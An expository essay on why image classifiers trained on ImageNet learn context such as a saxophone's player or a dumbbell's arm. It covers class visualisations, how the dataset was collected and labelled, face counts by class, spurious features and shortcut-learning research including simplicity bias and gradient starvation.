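# How training photographs put context into a classifier's idea of an object: the saxophone and its player

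## What is a class visualisation, and what does the saxophone example show?

A class visualisation is an image that a computer generates to get the highest possible score for one class, such as "saxophone", from a program that sorts photographs into classes. It tends to look like a distorted, repetitive version of the object, but for some classes it also shows other things. An image generated for "saxophone" can include a player, even though the class covers only the instrument and the only goal was a high saxophone score.

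The player probably comes from the training photographs. People often photograph saxophones while somebody is playing them, so a classifier trained on such photographs can learn the player along with the keys and the bell. The player is part of the context, which is everything in a photograph besides the labelled object, including people, other objects and the scene.

### Classifiers and the images that excite them

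The image classifier here is a neural network that takes an image and gives a score to each class on a fixed list. The classifier in *Lecture 11*, a set of Stanford teaching slides by Li, Adeli and colleagues (2024), takes an image of 224 by 224 pixels in three colour channels and outputs 1,000 numbers, called class scores, one for each class. In an invented example, a photograph might get 14 for "saxophone", 11 for "trombone" and −3 for "goldfish", so the classifier would answer "saxophone".

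A classifier computes its scores by passing the image through many layers of simple computing units. Networks typically had 10 to 30 layers at the time of *Inceptionism*, a Google blog post by Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka (2015). They wrote that the first layer might respond to edges or corners, the middle layers to shapes such as a door or a leaf, and the last few layers to complex things such as entire buildings. The network learns these responses in training, when engineers show it a great many labelled examples and gradually adjust its internal numbers until it gives the classifications they want.

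For most of the classifiers discussed below, those examples come from ImageNet, a collection of about 1.2 million labelled training photographs from the web, in 1,000 classes. The label "saxophone" applies to the whole photograph and does not mark which pixels belong to the instrument and which to the person holding it.

This leaves open what a trained classifier responds to. Feature visualisation is one way to find out. *Feature Visualization* (2017) describes it as answering questions about a network or its parts "by generating examples". Class visualisation applies the method to a class score. Software starts from random noise and changes the pixels in small steps that raise the score, usually under an image prior, a constraint that keeps the image similar to natural photographs. The classifier does not change during this process, so anything recognisable in the final image must come from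 what the classifier has learned, the constraint, or the starting noise.

### Dumbbells, barbells and brass

The best-documented case similar to the saxophone example is the dumbbell. Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka generated images for the class "dumbbell" from one of Google's networks and published four of them. The images showed dumbbells with a weightlifter's arm attached. The three took this as a sign that the network had failed to separate the dumbbell from its surroundings. They guessed at the cause, "Maybe it's never been shown a dumbbell without an arm holding it," but gave no count of arms in the training photographs. They thought such images could alert engineers to faults in training that they would not otherwise have suspected.

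A similar arm later appeared in an image of a different class. In *Image Generation with Classification Models I*, Badger used GoogLeNet, a 22-layer classifier from Google, to generate images for many ImageNet classes, including "barbell" (the long bar that a lifter raises with both hands, which ImageNet keeps separate from "dumbbell"). The barbell image includes an arm to pick up the bar. Badger presents this as an example of an earlier finding, that images generated for an object often contain peripheral features, and does not investigate the cause. The arm is therefore not limited to one set of pictures, but this is weaker evidence than a fully independent repetition, because Badger developed his procedure with Google's published images in mind and changed both method and model to get closer to their clarity.

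The musical example closest to the saxophone comes from *Peeking inside Convnets*, a 2016 blog post in which Audun Øygard used much the same technique to find out what individual units in a network respond to. In VGG-16, another ImageNet classifier, he found a unit that seemed to respond to "a brass instrument (with players as blobs)". The picture is evidence that the network represents instruments and players together somewhere. It doesn't show how much the unit adds to the score of any class, because the unit is an intermediate step in the calculation and several classes may draw on it. Øygard also did not name the saxophone, and "brass instrument" could just as well mean a trombone, since musicians class saxophones as woodwinds even though they are made of brass. He found the VGG-16 images much harder to interpret than those from VGG-S, a shallower network.

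The vaguer the blobs in a generated image are, the more the viewer has to fill in to see a player, and the harder it is to be sure that one is there. Øygard noticed that faces in VGG-S's images came out as flesh-coloured smears, even where the collar beneath was clear. He thought this might be an artefact of the visualisation, or that the network's task had never required the details of faces, or that the network lacked the capacity for them. Badger saw something related in GoogLeNet's image for "neck brace", where the faces look like those of animals. He attributes this to ImageNet having no classes that depend on telling human faces apart, while the network was trained on a great many dogs. If this is right, a player learned as context should look about as vague as these pictures do, because a network can use the rough shape and colour of a person without representing a person in any detail.

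The saxophone is less well documented. Mike Tyka, one of the three people behind the dumbbell images, showed GoogLeNet visualisations of a cello, a violin and a saxophone in *Class visualization with bilateral filters* in 2016. He smoothed the images with a filter that removes noise and preserves edges, then applied style transfer, which gives one picture the look of another, using a photograph as the source of the style. He does not mention a player, and the added style makes the pictures poor evidence about the classifier. Øygard's code page, *Notebook example of how to generate class visualizations with Caffe*, links to an album of all 1,000 ImageNet classes from that period but has no comment on saxophones either. It is unclear who first pointed out the player. The saxophone is a good illustration, but the reported observations are of the dumbbell, the barbell and the VGG-16 unit.

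In *Drawing with GoogLeNet* (2015), Øygard generated two classes, "gorilla" and "French horn", close to each other in one picture. The result looks like a gorilla playing the French horn. He made a number of such mixtures and chose the best results. The gorilla is there because he chose to include it, but a reader who didn't know that could easily mistake the picture for another example of learned context.

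Researchers also disagree about how to interpret context that appears unasked. Mordvintsev and his co-authors treated the arm as a discovery about the network. *VITAL* (2025), which presents a newer way of making class visualisations, counts irrelevant background features as a weakness of an older method, DeepInversion, and gives the image for "candle" as an example. Both readings can be correct in their own cases. If two methods are applied to the same classifier and only one produces a certain background, that background may be due in good part to the method.

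### Core and spurious features

Calling an arm "irrelevant" assumes a view of what belongs to a dumbbell. Mordvintsev and colleagues gave the example of a fork, which needs a handle and two to four tines but can have any shape, size, colour or orientation. Engineers hope training will pick out the handle and tines and discard the rest.

*Spuriosity Rankings* (2022) distinguishes between core and spurious features. A core feature is a visual pattern that is part of the class object, like fur for an otter. A spurious feature is one that an image can lack and still belong to the class, and that can also occur in images of other classes. For the saxophone, the keys and the bell are core features. The player's hands and shoulders are spurious, since a saxophone on a stand is still a saxophone, and hands and shoulders also appear in photographs of trombonists.

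By that definition, a feature can be spurious even if the classifier ignores it. Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues (2022), in *Spurious Features Everywhere*, use the word more narrowly. They call a feature correlated with a class if it often occurs alongside the object without implying that the object is there, and spurious if the classifier also picks it up as a feature of the class. The narrower sense is more useful here because it distinguishes what appears together in the photographs from what the classifier has learned. From here on, a spurious feature is a feature of the context, rather than of the object, that raises the class score.

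Someone still has to decide what is part of the object, and in *Salient ImageNet* (2021) crowd workers did this. For each unit, they saw the five images that activated it most strongly, with heatmaps of the important pixels and a picture that exaggerated the relevant pattern. They then judged whether the unit responded to the main object, a separate object or the background. The majority answer determined whether the feature was labelled core or spurious. The paper concedes that this method may fail for signals with no particular location in the image, such as gender and race.

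For some classes, it is hard to separate the object from its context. The supplement to the later conference version of Neuhaus and colleagues' paper, *Spurious Features Everywhere* (2023), gives the example of "groom" from an earlier survey that also used majority votes. Four units responded to much the same thing, but the labellers marked three of them spurious and one core, most of them by three votes to two. A saxophone is easier to separate from its context than a groom, but a player's fingers cover some of the keys. A classifier that responds to "keys with fingers on them" has therefore learned a pattern that includes both the instrument and its player.

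### Three claims in one picture

People who cite the saxophone image usually want it to support three claims: that many training photographs of saxophones include players, that a player in the image raises the classifier's saxophone score, and that without a player the classifier misses saxophones it would otherwise have recognised. One of these claims can be true while another is false, and a class visualisation is at best evidence for the second.

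Checking the claim about the data requires counting photographs. Neuhaus and colleagues did this for the class "hummingbird", where the context is a bird feeder. The feeder is visible in 15% of the training images and partly visible in another 15%. It became a spurious feature even though most of the photographs do not show one. Google's guess that its network had never seen a dumbbell without an arm may therefore be stronger than necessary. A high count would not prove that a model had learned the association either, since Neuhaus and colleagues also observe that not every model picks up every correlation in its training data.

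To show that the classifier uses the context, researchers have to vary the context and watch the output. Neuhaus and colleagues looked for photographs that contained the context but not the object. They collected ten pictures of bird feeders without hummingbirds, using no automated filtering, and one of their classifiers labelled six of them "hummingbird". Ten pictures are few, but the result is hard to explain if the classifier responds only to the bird. One of their closest examples to the saxophonist is "racket", where the context was a tennis court or a player. Four ImageNet classifiers all labelled some photographs "racket" that contained no racket. Neuhaus and colleagues call a spurious feature harmful when it can trigger the class alone in this way.

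A harmful feature in this sense causes false alarms. The saxophone example suggests a different error, in which the classifier misses a saxophone in a shop window or an open case. Evidence of false alarms does not show that a classifier also makes this second error. A classifier can label an empty feeder "hummingbird" and still recognise a hummingbird in mid-air, because it has also learned features of the bird itself. The classic example of a miss, which Neuhaus and colleagues take from earlier work, is a classifier that fails to recognise a cow on a beach because there is no grass. An ordinary accuracy figure may reveal neither problem, because a classifier that relies on surroundings will still be right if the test photographs pair objects with the same surroundings as the training photographs.

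More evidence about the dumbbell has appeared since 2015. Neuhaus and colleagues assembled 75 photographs for each of 100 classes, including the dumbbell, that show a spurious feature and no class object. They drew these from images that at least two of four classifiers had assigned to the class. ImageNet classifiers therefore label some photographs "dumbbell" that contain no dumbbell. This does not establish that an arm causes the label, since a bench or the rest of the gym could also cause it.

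## Why do training photographs of an object so often share the same context?

ImageNet's builders found photographs of saxophones through search engines, so they could collect only pictures that somebody had taken and put on the web with searchable text. Crowd workers then checked that each picture showed a saxophone. The builders wanted varied backgrounds, but their procedure had no step for counting or balancing what surrounded the object. If most of the search results showed somebody playing, most of the training pictures did too.

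### From a noun to a page of search results

ImageNet took its categories from WordNet, a database of English that groups words with the same meaning into sets called synsets and arranges them from general to specific. Deng, Dong and colleagues (2009), in *ImageNet*, aimed to find 500 to 1,000 photographs for most of WordNet's roughly 80,000 noun synsets. Musical instruments were among the first twelve branches they filled, with 164 synsets and about 110,000 images. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) explains that the organisers of an annual image recognition competition later chose the 1,000 classes so that no class contains another.

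For each synset, Deng and colleagues sent the synonyms as queries to several image search engines. An engine typically returned only a few hundred to a thousand images per query, so they added queries such as "whippet dog" and "whippet greyhound" for "whippet", and translated queries into Chinese, Spanish, Dutch and Italian. This gave them over 10,000 candidate images per synset on average, which they needed because, by an earlier estimate, only about 10% of image search results were accurate.

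None of these rules for making queries mentions surroundings. Nobody searched for saxophones on stands or in open cases, so the candidate photographs had whatever context the search engines' top results had. The organisers could get different surroundings by searching for them. For a separate task, finding every object in a picture, Russakovsky and colleagues used queries such as "African safari" to get scenes with several animals.

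The engines could only return photographs that people had taken and uploaded. The competition's photographs came from Flickr, a photo-sharing site, and from other search engines. Tommasi, Patricia and colleagues describe "capture bias" as the effect of the camera and of the collector's preferences, such as those for viewpoint and lighting. Preferences about when to take a photograph work in much the same way. People are more likely to photograph a saxophone at a concert or parade than in its case, unless the owner wants to sell it. This explanation of which photographs were available is plausible but isn't based on measurements.

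Search engines may narrow the range further. *Image recognition from raw labels collected without annotators* (2019) built its training set from Flickr tags and avoided Google's image search, because such engines rely on models trained on clean, labelled examples. A model of that kind could put the most typical saxophone pictures first, along with their typical surroundings. The paper gives the engines' reliance on these models as a reason to expect bias, but does not measure that bias. It also describes the engines of 2019, about a decade after the first ImageNet searches.

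In *Large image datasets*, Prabhu and Birhane (2020) used automatic tools to estimate the gender of the people in photographs that searches had returned for 17 classes of musical instrument. Harp, cello, oboe, flute and violin leaned most strongly towards women, and drum, banjo, trombone, trumpet and saxophone most strongly towards men. This pattern matches western stereotypes found in earlier research about who plays which instrument, and Prabhu and Birhane blame a western slant in the search engine. If they are right, a network trained on these pictures is shown a fairly specific sort of person next to the saxophone. The estimates are rough, though. Prabhu and Birhane themselves consider guessing gender from appearance scientifically flawed, and their two tools agreed less well on gender (a correlation of 0.72 across classes) than on the number of people (0.97).

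### What the crowd workers checked

Deng and colleagues paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to remove the wrong pictures. Each worker saw a set of candidate images with a definition of the synset and a link to Wikipedia, and marked the images that contained the object. To keep the images diverse, the researchers encouraged workers to accept an image even if it was cluttered, showed other objects or had something covering part of the object. At least ten workers voted on each image in a first sample from each synset, and an algorithm used those votes to set how much agreement the remaining images needed.

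When an independent group reviewed the checked images in 80 synsets of mammals and vehicles, an average of 99.7% were correct. But "correct" means only that the image contains the object. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 of 10,000 candidates show a saxophone, 700 with a player and 300 without. A perfect check would discard the other 9,000 and keep these 1,000, so 70% of the training photographs would include a player, the same share as among the candidates that show a saxophone.

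Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2020) found in *From ImageNet to Image Classification* that even the check on the object was less reliable than it seems, because workers judged one proposed label at a time without knowing the other classes. When the researchers repeated this kind of check with several possible labels per image, workers accepted another label at least as often as the official one for nearly 40% of the images. The researchers concluded that the automated search, with its errors and biases, may largely determine which images end up in a class.

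Deng and colleagues tested for diversity, but their test could not have detected a recurring player. They averaged all the images of a synset into one small picture and measured its file size after compression. Varied images average out to a grey blur, which compresses to a small file. ImageNet was more diverse by this measure than an older collection, Caltech 101, on the four synsets they compared. A class with a player in every photograph would also average out to a blur if the players stood in different places and wore different clothes.

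### How many of the photographs show people

The most careful count is of faces. Yang, Yau and colleagues (2021) made it for *A Study of Face Obfuscation in ImageNet*, because they wanted to blur the faces in the competition's images to protect people's privacy. They ran Amazon's face detector over all 1,431,093 images and had crowd workers correct the results. They found 562,626 faces in 243,198 images, 17% of the total. Even in 20 classes chosen because the detector was likely to do badly on them, the corrected annotations averaged 1.25 false faces and 0.95 missed faces per 50 images, so the overall figure should be fairly accurate.

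The average hides large differences between classes. Faces appear in 97.5% of the images of "bridegroom" and in 0.1% of those of "rock beauty", a saltwater fish. In 106 of the 1,000 classes, more than half of the images contain a face. Yang and colleagues also give figures for some larger groups of classes:

| Group | Classes | Images | Share with at least one face |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clothing | 49 | 62,471 | 58.90% |
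| Musical instrument | 26 | 33,779 | 47.64% |
| Wheeled vehicle | 44 | 57,055 | 35.30% |
| Insect | 27 | 35,097 | 1.81% |
| Bird | 59 | 76,536 | 1.69% |

Nearly half of the instrument photographs show a face, almost three times the overall rate. But the 26 instruments may differ a great deal from one another, so this figure is a poor guide to the saxophone. Steel drums, for example, are among the ten classes in which the detector found the most faces. Neither Yang and colleagues nor Prabhu and Birhane give a figure for the class "sax, saxophone". Prabhu and Birhane released statistics for each of the 1,000 classes, though, so an automatic estimate for the saxophone should be easy to obtain.

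A face is also an imperfect sign that a picture includes a player. The count misses saxophonists seen from behind and pictures that show only hands and keys, and it includes faces in the audience. I expect missed players to matter more in close-ups and audience faces in concert pictures. No published correction exists for either error.

Prabhu and Birhane report much lower numbers, with a prevalence of people in the dataset of 7.6% using one automatic tool and 10.3% using another. These percentages seem to be the number of people divided by the number of images. The first tool found 101,070 people in 83,436 images, which is only about 6% of the roughly 1.3 million images it examined. The gap between 6% and 17% probably comes from the detectors. Yang and colleagues chose theirs because it worked best on small faces and groups, and then had humans correct its results, which Prabhu and Birhane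 did not do for their count. Prabhu and Birhane's two tools agree closely on which classes contain more people, so the ranking of the classes may be more reliable than the totals.

Nearly half of musical instrument photographs show a player, well above the share of hummingbird photographs that show a feeder. Instruments therefore meet at least the first condition for a classifier to learn the player as part of the object.

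### One label for everything in the frame

Each photograph's single label came from the search query, before anybody had looked at the picture. ImageNet could include a photograph found by searching for "saxophone" only under that label. *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (2026) makes the same criticism of ImageNet's labels and adds that the label often does not match the image's dominant object.

As a result, the same photograph can appear under two labels. *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favourite Dataset* (2024) discusses an earlier study that found groups of duplicate images in which every copy had a different label. This probably happened because ImageNet's builders removed duplicates only within each class, wrongly assuming that copies of one image could not have different labels.

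Tsipras and colleagues measured how often an image contains more than its label covers. They took 10,000 images, ten from each class, and used the best guesses of ten classifiers to list possible labels for each. Workers first removed the labels that did not fit. Other workers then chose one label for each separate object and identified the main object. In 2,156 of the images, more than a fifth, the workers found objects from at least two ImageNet classes. In 650 of those, most workers chose a main object that did not match the official label. In a typical case, the official label is "pickelhaube", a spiked German helmet, but the more prominent object is the military uniform below it, which has its own class.

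The share of images with several labels depends on how thoroughly annotators check them. *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers* (2026) reports new labels for 625 classes, with trained annotators marking every object that belongs to any ImageNet class. About 40% of these images received several labels, and about 5% contained nothing that fits any class. The annotators saw a classifier's top 20 guesses for each image, which helped them remember the classes but may also have led them to add extra labels. The 40% figure covers only the selected classes, so it does not directly contradict the earlier one.

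Neither study counts saxophone players. Only three of ImageNet's 1,000 classes are kinds of people: scuba diver, bridegroom and baseball player. In a photograph of a saxophonist against a plain wall, the saxophone may be the only object with an ImageNet class, so Tsipras and colleagues' method would treat the photograph as a single-object image even though a person fills most of the frame. Adding every missing ImageNet label would not fix this, because saxophonists have no class and so nothing in the labels separates the player from the instrument. A uniform in a photograph of a helmet, by contrast, can get its own label, and other photographs teach the network that uniforms are a separate class.

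The organisers knew that a program could get the label right by using an object's surroundings. In 2011 they added a task in which the program also has to draw a box around the object. According to Russakovsky and colleagues, the purpose was to test whether algorithms learn the object itself and not its context. People drew boxes on some of the training images too, but the classification task uses only the label. Even a box would not exclude the player completely. Yang and colleagues calculated that faces cover on average 29% of the box around a harmonica. A saxophone is further from the face, but its box would still include the player's hands and part of the body.

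### Crops that leave out the instrument

During training, a network usually receives only part of each photograph. For instance, Yang and colleagues trained their networks on random crops of 224 by 224 pixels and flipped some of them left to right. They went through the training images 90 times, so each photograph supplied up to 90 different crops, all with the full photograph's label.

Some of these crops miss the object. *Re-labeling ImageNet* (2021) gives the example of a photograph labeled "ox" that also contains a barn and a fence. A crop can show only the barn and still be labeled "ox". Even when a photograph contains objects from only one class, a random crop often contains no foreground object.

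In an invented example, a photograph is 448 pixels wide and 224 high. The player fills the middle 224 pixels and holds the saxophone out to the side, in the rightmost 112 pixels. The left edge of a random 224-pixel square crop can fall anywhere from pixel 0 to pixel 224. The crop misses the saxophone whenever that edge is at or before pixel 112, which happens about half the time, and these crops all contain at least half of the player. Over 90 training passes, this one photograph would give the network about 45 pictures of a person without a saxophone, all labelled "saxophone".

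Real photographs would usually give fewer crops of the player without the saxophone. Most players hold the instrument in front of the body, so a crop that includes the body also includes some of the brass. Other crops may cut off the player's head and leave a close-up of the keys, which is a better example of a saxophone than the original photograph. Cropping therefore adds examples of context without the object, but it doesn't necessarily raise the share of training examples that show a player.

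### Telling datasets apart

If every collection of photographs were a fair sample of the visual world, nobody could tell which collection a picture came from. Torralba and Efros (2011), in *Unbiased Look at Dataset Bias*, turned this idea into a game called "Name That Dataset". Their web page lists twelve datasets for the game, including ImageNet, Caltech 101 and Tiny Images, so guessing at random would be right one time in twelve. Some are easy to identify for trivial reasons (one is a set of cars), but Torralba and Efros complained more generally that some datasets meant to represent the visual world had become closed worlds of their own.

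Much larger and more varied collections have not solved the problem. *Understanding Bias in Large-Scale Visual Datasets* (2024) describes a network trained to identify which of three such collections, YFCC100M, CC12M and DataComp-1B, an image came from. After training on a million images from each, the network was right on 82.0% of new images, compared with 33% for guessing. To find out what information the network was using, the researchers altered the images to keep only one kind of information and trained a new network on the altered images. For example, they turned photographs into depth maps, which keep a scene's layout but discard its textures. If a network can still identify the collection from depth maps, the collections must differ in their layouts.

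The 82% shows that each collection has regularities of its own, but these could be in colours or textures as well as in which objects appear together. *What Are We Really Measuring?* (2026) lists studies that have nevertheless used the method to look for bias in pictures of number plates, datasets for recognising emotions and 15 sets of brain scans.

*What Makes ImageNet Look Unlike LAION* (2023) describes an attempt to rebuild ImageNet from LAION, a collection of hundreds of millions of web images with their accompanying text. The new dataset covered the same classes, but its images were chosen by how well their text matched the class, whereas ImageNet's builders had asked people to look at the pictures. The result looked very unlike ImageNet. The share of saxophone photographs with a player in them may therefore also depend on how the images were selected, and a count made in ImageNet may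 not hold for another collection.

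## Why does a classifier learn the context as well as the object?

A classifier learns the player along with the saxophone because players help it label the training photographs correctly. If people appear more often with saxophones than with other objects, a player in the picture makes "saxophone" a better guess, and a classifier that ignores players makes more mistakes. Researchers have found that training can also make a network rely on context more than the photographs justify, even in tasks where the object alone is enough to get every answer right.

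### Adding up the evidence

In an invented example, one image in 1,000 shows a saxophone. A player appears in 80% of the saxophone images and in 15% of the others. Part of the classifier detects the instrument itself, firing on 90% of saxophone images and, by mistake, on 0.05% of the others. The two cues are independent given the class, meaning that within each group of images the detector fires at the same rate with and without a player.

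The easiest way to combine the cues is with log-odds. The odds of "saxophone" are the probability that the image shows one divided by the probability that it doesn't, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of that ratio. Before any cues are counted, the log-odds are ln(0.001/0.999) = −6.91. Each independent cue adds the logarithm of how many times more common it is among saxophone images than among others. The detector adds ln(0.90/0.0005) = 7.50 when it fires. A player adds ln(0.80/0.15) = 1.67, and the absence of a player adds ln(0.20/0.85) = −1.45. For an instrument with a player, the log-odds are −6.91 + 7.50 + 1.67 = 2.26, which is a probability of about 0.91. For an instrument alone, they are −0.86, which is a probability of about 0.30.

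| Cues in the image (invented numbers) | Log-odds | Probability of a saxophone | Saxophone images per million | Other images per million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instrument and player | 2.3 | 0.91 | 720 | 75 |
| Instrument alone | −0.9 | 0.30 | 180 | 425 |
| Player alone | −7.5 | 0.0005 | 80 | 149,775 |
| Neither | −10.7 | 0.00002 | 20 | 848,725 |

A classifier that answers "saxophone" whenever the probability is above one half gives that answer only when it finds both cues. In a million images, it misses 280 saxophones and raises 75 false alarms, for a total of 355 errors. A classifier that ignores players and relies on the detector misses only 100 saxophones but raises about 500 false alarms, or about 600 errors in all. Using the context therefore removes about two fifths of the errors, but it also makes the classifier reject all 180 saxophones that its detector found without a player.

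Suppose the same classifier sorts the pictures in a shop catalogue, where players appear in 5% of all images, whatever the class. Saxophones are as rare as before, and the detector works as well. The absence of a player no longer changes the odds of a saxophone, so the correct log-odds for an instrument alone are −6.91 + 7.50 = 0.59, a probability of about 0.64. The classifier still gives a probability of 0.30 and labels the image "not a saxophone". In a million catalogue images it makes about 980 errors, compared with about 600 for the classifier that ignores players.

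Training pushes a network towards the probabilities in the table. The usual measure of error in training is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct label. A saxophone image that gets 0.91 adds about 0.1 to the error, and one that gets 0.30 adds about 1.2. Over many images, the average error is lowest when the network's probabilities match the frequencies in the training data. A network that gives an unplayed saxophone 0.30 has therefore correctly learned the frequencies in its training photographs.

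How much the player helps depends on the assumption of independence. If most of the detector's false alarms are trombones, which also tend to appear with players, a player is weaker evidence that the instrument is a saxophone. If 80% of the false alarms included a player, as 80% of the saxophone images do, the player would add no information once the detector had fired, and the probability of a saxophone would be 0.64 with or without a player.

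### When the object is enough

If a classifier could detect saxophones perfectly, it would do best to ignore the player. ImageNet comes fairly close to this situation, since crowd workers checked each photograph for the object. But when a random crop leaves out the saxophone, the player is the best evidence available.

Networks use context even when the object alone determines the label. In *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023) describe a standard task in which a network sorts celebrities' faces by hair colour. The hair determines the label, so the person's gender adds no information, but networks with ordinary training still use it.

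Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, compared a trained network with a statistically optimal classifier. They trained ResNet-18, an 18-layer image classifier, on Waterbirds, a dataset of water birds and land birds against water and land backgrounds. The bird predicted the label 99% of the time, and the researchers varied how well the background predicted it. As the background became more reliable in training, the network's accuracy fell on test pictures where the bird and background didn't match. It fell much further than the optimal classifier's would have, so the statistics of the training images explain only part of the network's use of the background.

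### Features that are easy to extract

Hermann and colleagues distinguish how well a feature predicts the label from how easily a network can extract it, which they call availability. To test the effect of availability, they drew a circle and a square on each image, with each shape's colour correlated with the class, and made one shape more available by enlarging it. ResNet-18 relied too much on the larger shape, even when the smaller one was the better predictor. A player usually fills more of a photograph than the saxophone does, so the player may also be more available to the network. The comparison is loose, because recognising a person is more complex than detecting the colour of a shape.

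Hermann and colleagues also analyzed how a feature's signal strength trades off against its accuracy in a very wide two-layer network. If the network has nonlinear units, it relies more on the feature with the larger product *a*μ, where *a* is the factor that scales the feature's signal and μ measures how far apart the feature places the two classes. A cue that is right 90% of the time has μ ≈ 1.28, and one that is right 85% of the time has μ ≈ 1.04. By this rule, the network relies more on the less accurate cue once that cue's signal is about 1.24 times as large as the other's. Linear networks show no such bias in the same analysis. Because the derivation depends on several approximations, it predicts the direction of the effect better than its size. In separate experiments on artificial data, the bias also grew with the depth of the network.

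Simplicity can give a feature a similar advantage. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, joined two pictures into one: a handwritten digit from the MNIST collection and a small photograph of a vehicle from CIFAR-10. In one class, a zero always appeared with a car. In the other, a one always appeared with a truck. Either half was enough to identify the class, but the digits are much easier to tell apart. The researchers trained four kinds of network on 50,000 such pairs, and all four got every answer right. Replacing the vehicles with randomly chosen ones made no difference to the predictions, but with random digits the networks did no better than guessing. The vehicles could still be learned, since GoogLeNet reached 95.4% accuracy when it had to classify them alone.

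In that experiment, ignoring the vehicles didn't reduce accuracy as long as the digits stayed reliable. Shah and colleagues also built an artificial dataset where ignoring the more complex features did reduce accuracy. One feature could separate the classes with a single cut-off point, but with at most 95% accuracy. Each of the other features could separate them perfectly, but needed several cut-off points because the classes alternated along its range. Small networks trained on all the features used only the simple one and classified about 95% of the test examples correctly. Without the simple feature, the same networks reached 100%.

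Such a complete preference may not carry over to photographs. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, point out that the earlier demonstrations used partly artificial datasets because features are easier to define in them. Even for the digits and vehicles, the result may depend on the method, since *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) describes a way of finding networks that do use the vehicles. Shah and colleagues only hypothesize that spurious features tend to be simple, which is plausible for a green background but less obvious for a saxophonist.

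At coarse scales, a classifier may learn the player more easily than the saxophone. *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning* (2026) reports that networks learned from a few low-frequency components of images, which carry broad variations in brightness and colour, even though the many high-frequency components predicted the label better. A person's outline is easier to make out in a blurred photograph than a saxophone's keys are. But the experiments covered images in which texture matters most, and nobody has run this comparison on musical instruments.

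With more photographs, a classifier may rely less on the simple cue. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Kasetty, Nishikawa-Toomey and Sridhar, 2026) treats learning as finding the shortest description of the labels, which consists of a rule plus corrections for the rule's mistakes. In an invented example, a rule about players takes 10 bits to describe and needs 0.5 bits of corrections per photograph, while a rule about instruments takes 500 bits and needs 0.1. For 100 photographs, the player rule gives the shorter description, at 60 bits against 510, but for 10,000 the instrument rule does, at 1,500 bits against 5,010. The theory also predicts that more data can lead a network to learn complex, unreliable cues from the surroundings, because describing them would take more bits than it saved in a smaller collection. In tests on partly artificial data, networks switched features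 in the predicted order.

### How one feature holds back another

A network learns less from a photograph as it becomes more confident of the correct class. In training with cross-entropy, each image pushes up the score of its correct class with a strength of 1 − *p*, where *p* is the probability the network already gives that class. The strength is 0.50 for a saxophone photograph at 0.50 and 0.01 for one at 0.99. If the network already gives most saxophone photographs a probability of 0.99 because they show a player, those photographs do little to strengthen its response to the keys and the bell. Photographs without a player still have a strong effect, but there are fewer of them.

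*On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) named this effect "gradient starvation" and described how frequent features slow the learning of rarer ones. Frequency alone would favour the saxophone over its player, since nearly every full photograph in the class shows the instrument and only some show a player. The player can slow the learning of the saxophone only if the network learns the player faster for some other reason, such as its size or simplicity.

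*Gradient Starvation* (2020) gives a more general proof that, in a simplified network with two linked features, making the stronger feature stronger reduces the trained network's response to the weaker one. The researchers also trained a network with 500 hidden units on points in a plane, where the two classes formed interlocking curves. The network learned a curved boundary that used both coordinates. When they moved the classes apart just enough for a straight line to separate them, a newly trained network used only the horizontal coordinate. Longer training and several standard adjustments did not restore the curved boundary.

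The same researchers trained ResNet-50 to recognise blond hair in CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs. Only 1,387 of the roughly 162,000 training images, or 0.85%, showed blond men. The network classified 94.6% of test images correctly, but only 40.4% of those showing blond men, its worst group. When the researchers added a penalty on large scores, accuracy for that group rose to 83.2%. The photographs therefore contained enough information to recognise blond men that ordinary training had not used. The result fits gradient starvation but does not prove it, partly because the researchers tuned the penalty separately for each hair colour.

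Their best-known test is weaker evidence for gradient starvation. They coloured handwritten digits so that the colour agreed with the label 90% of the time in one half of the training data and 80% in the other, but only 10% of the time in the test images. An ordinary network scored 23.7% on the test. But the researchers had also deliberately made a quarter of the labels wrong, so a digit's shape could predict its label only 75% of the time. Colour was the better cue in training, and a classifier that relied on it entirely would have scored about 10% on the test. Gradient starvation is therefore not needed to explain the network's failure.

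LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026) analyze this competition during training mathematically in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*. In their task, the label depends on whether two numbers, each +1 or −1, are the same or different. Neither number alone gives any information about the label, much as a single curve of metal does not identify a saxophone. A third, spurious number does not determine the label but agrees with it in most examples. A two-layer network learns the spurious number first and exponentially fast, which suppresses learning of the other two. If the examples where the spurious number disagrees with the label are rare enough, accuracy approaches 0% on them and 100% on the rest as the number of inputs grows.

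That proof requires the share of exceptions to shrink towards zero as the number of inputs grows. If exceptions remain a fixed share, LaBonte and Muthukumar have preliminary evidence that the network eventually learns the true rule as well, without forgetting the spurious number. Saxophones are probably closer to this case. Some training photographs are likely to show the instrument without a player, so a network could learn to recognise both the instrument and the player.

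Gradient starvation can also help when the dominant feature is just as reliable in new images, because learning little else can keep the network from picking up accidental details of its training set. For example, a classifier that relies on the player might not learn the pattern of a particular stage curtain.

### Cross-entropy and margins

Cross-entropy never reaches zero, so greater confidence still lowers it after the network has every answer right. In a task with two classes, labelled +1 and −1, the margin of an example is the network's score multiplied by the label. A correct answer has a positive margin, which grows with confidence. If a linear model can separate the classes, long training with cross-entropy moves it towards the max-margin solution. This solution has the smallest weights, measured by the sum of their squares, that give every example a margin of at least 1, and those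 weights don't necessarily use the object.

Puli and colleagues demonstrated this with 1,000 training examples of 300 numbers each. One number was always equal to the label. Another, the shortcut, was +10 or −10, and its sign matched the label in 90% of examples. The other 298 were random noise. After 50,000 passes through the data, a linear model got every training example right, but its accuracy fell below 40% on test examples where the shortcut matched the label only 10% of the time. A model that used only the number equal to the label would have scored 100% on both the training and test examples.

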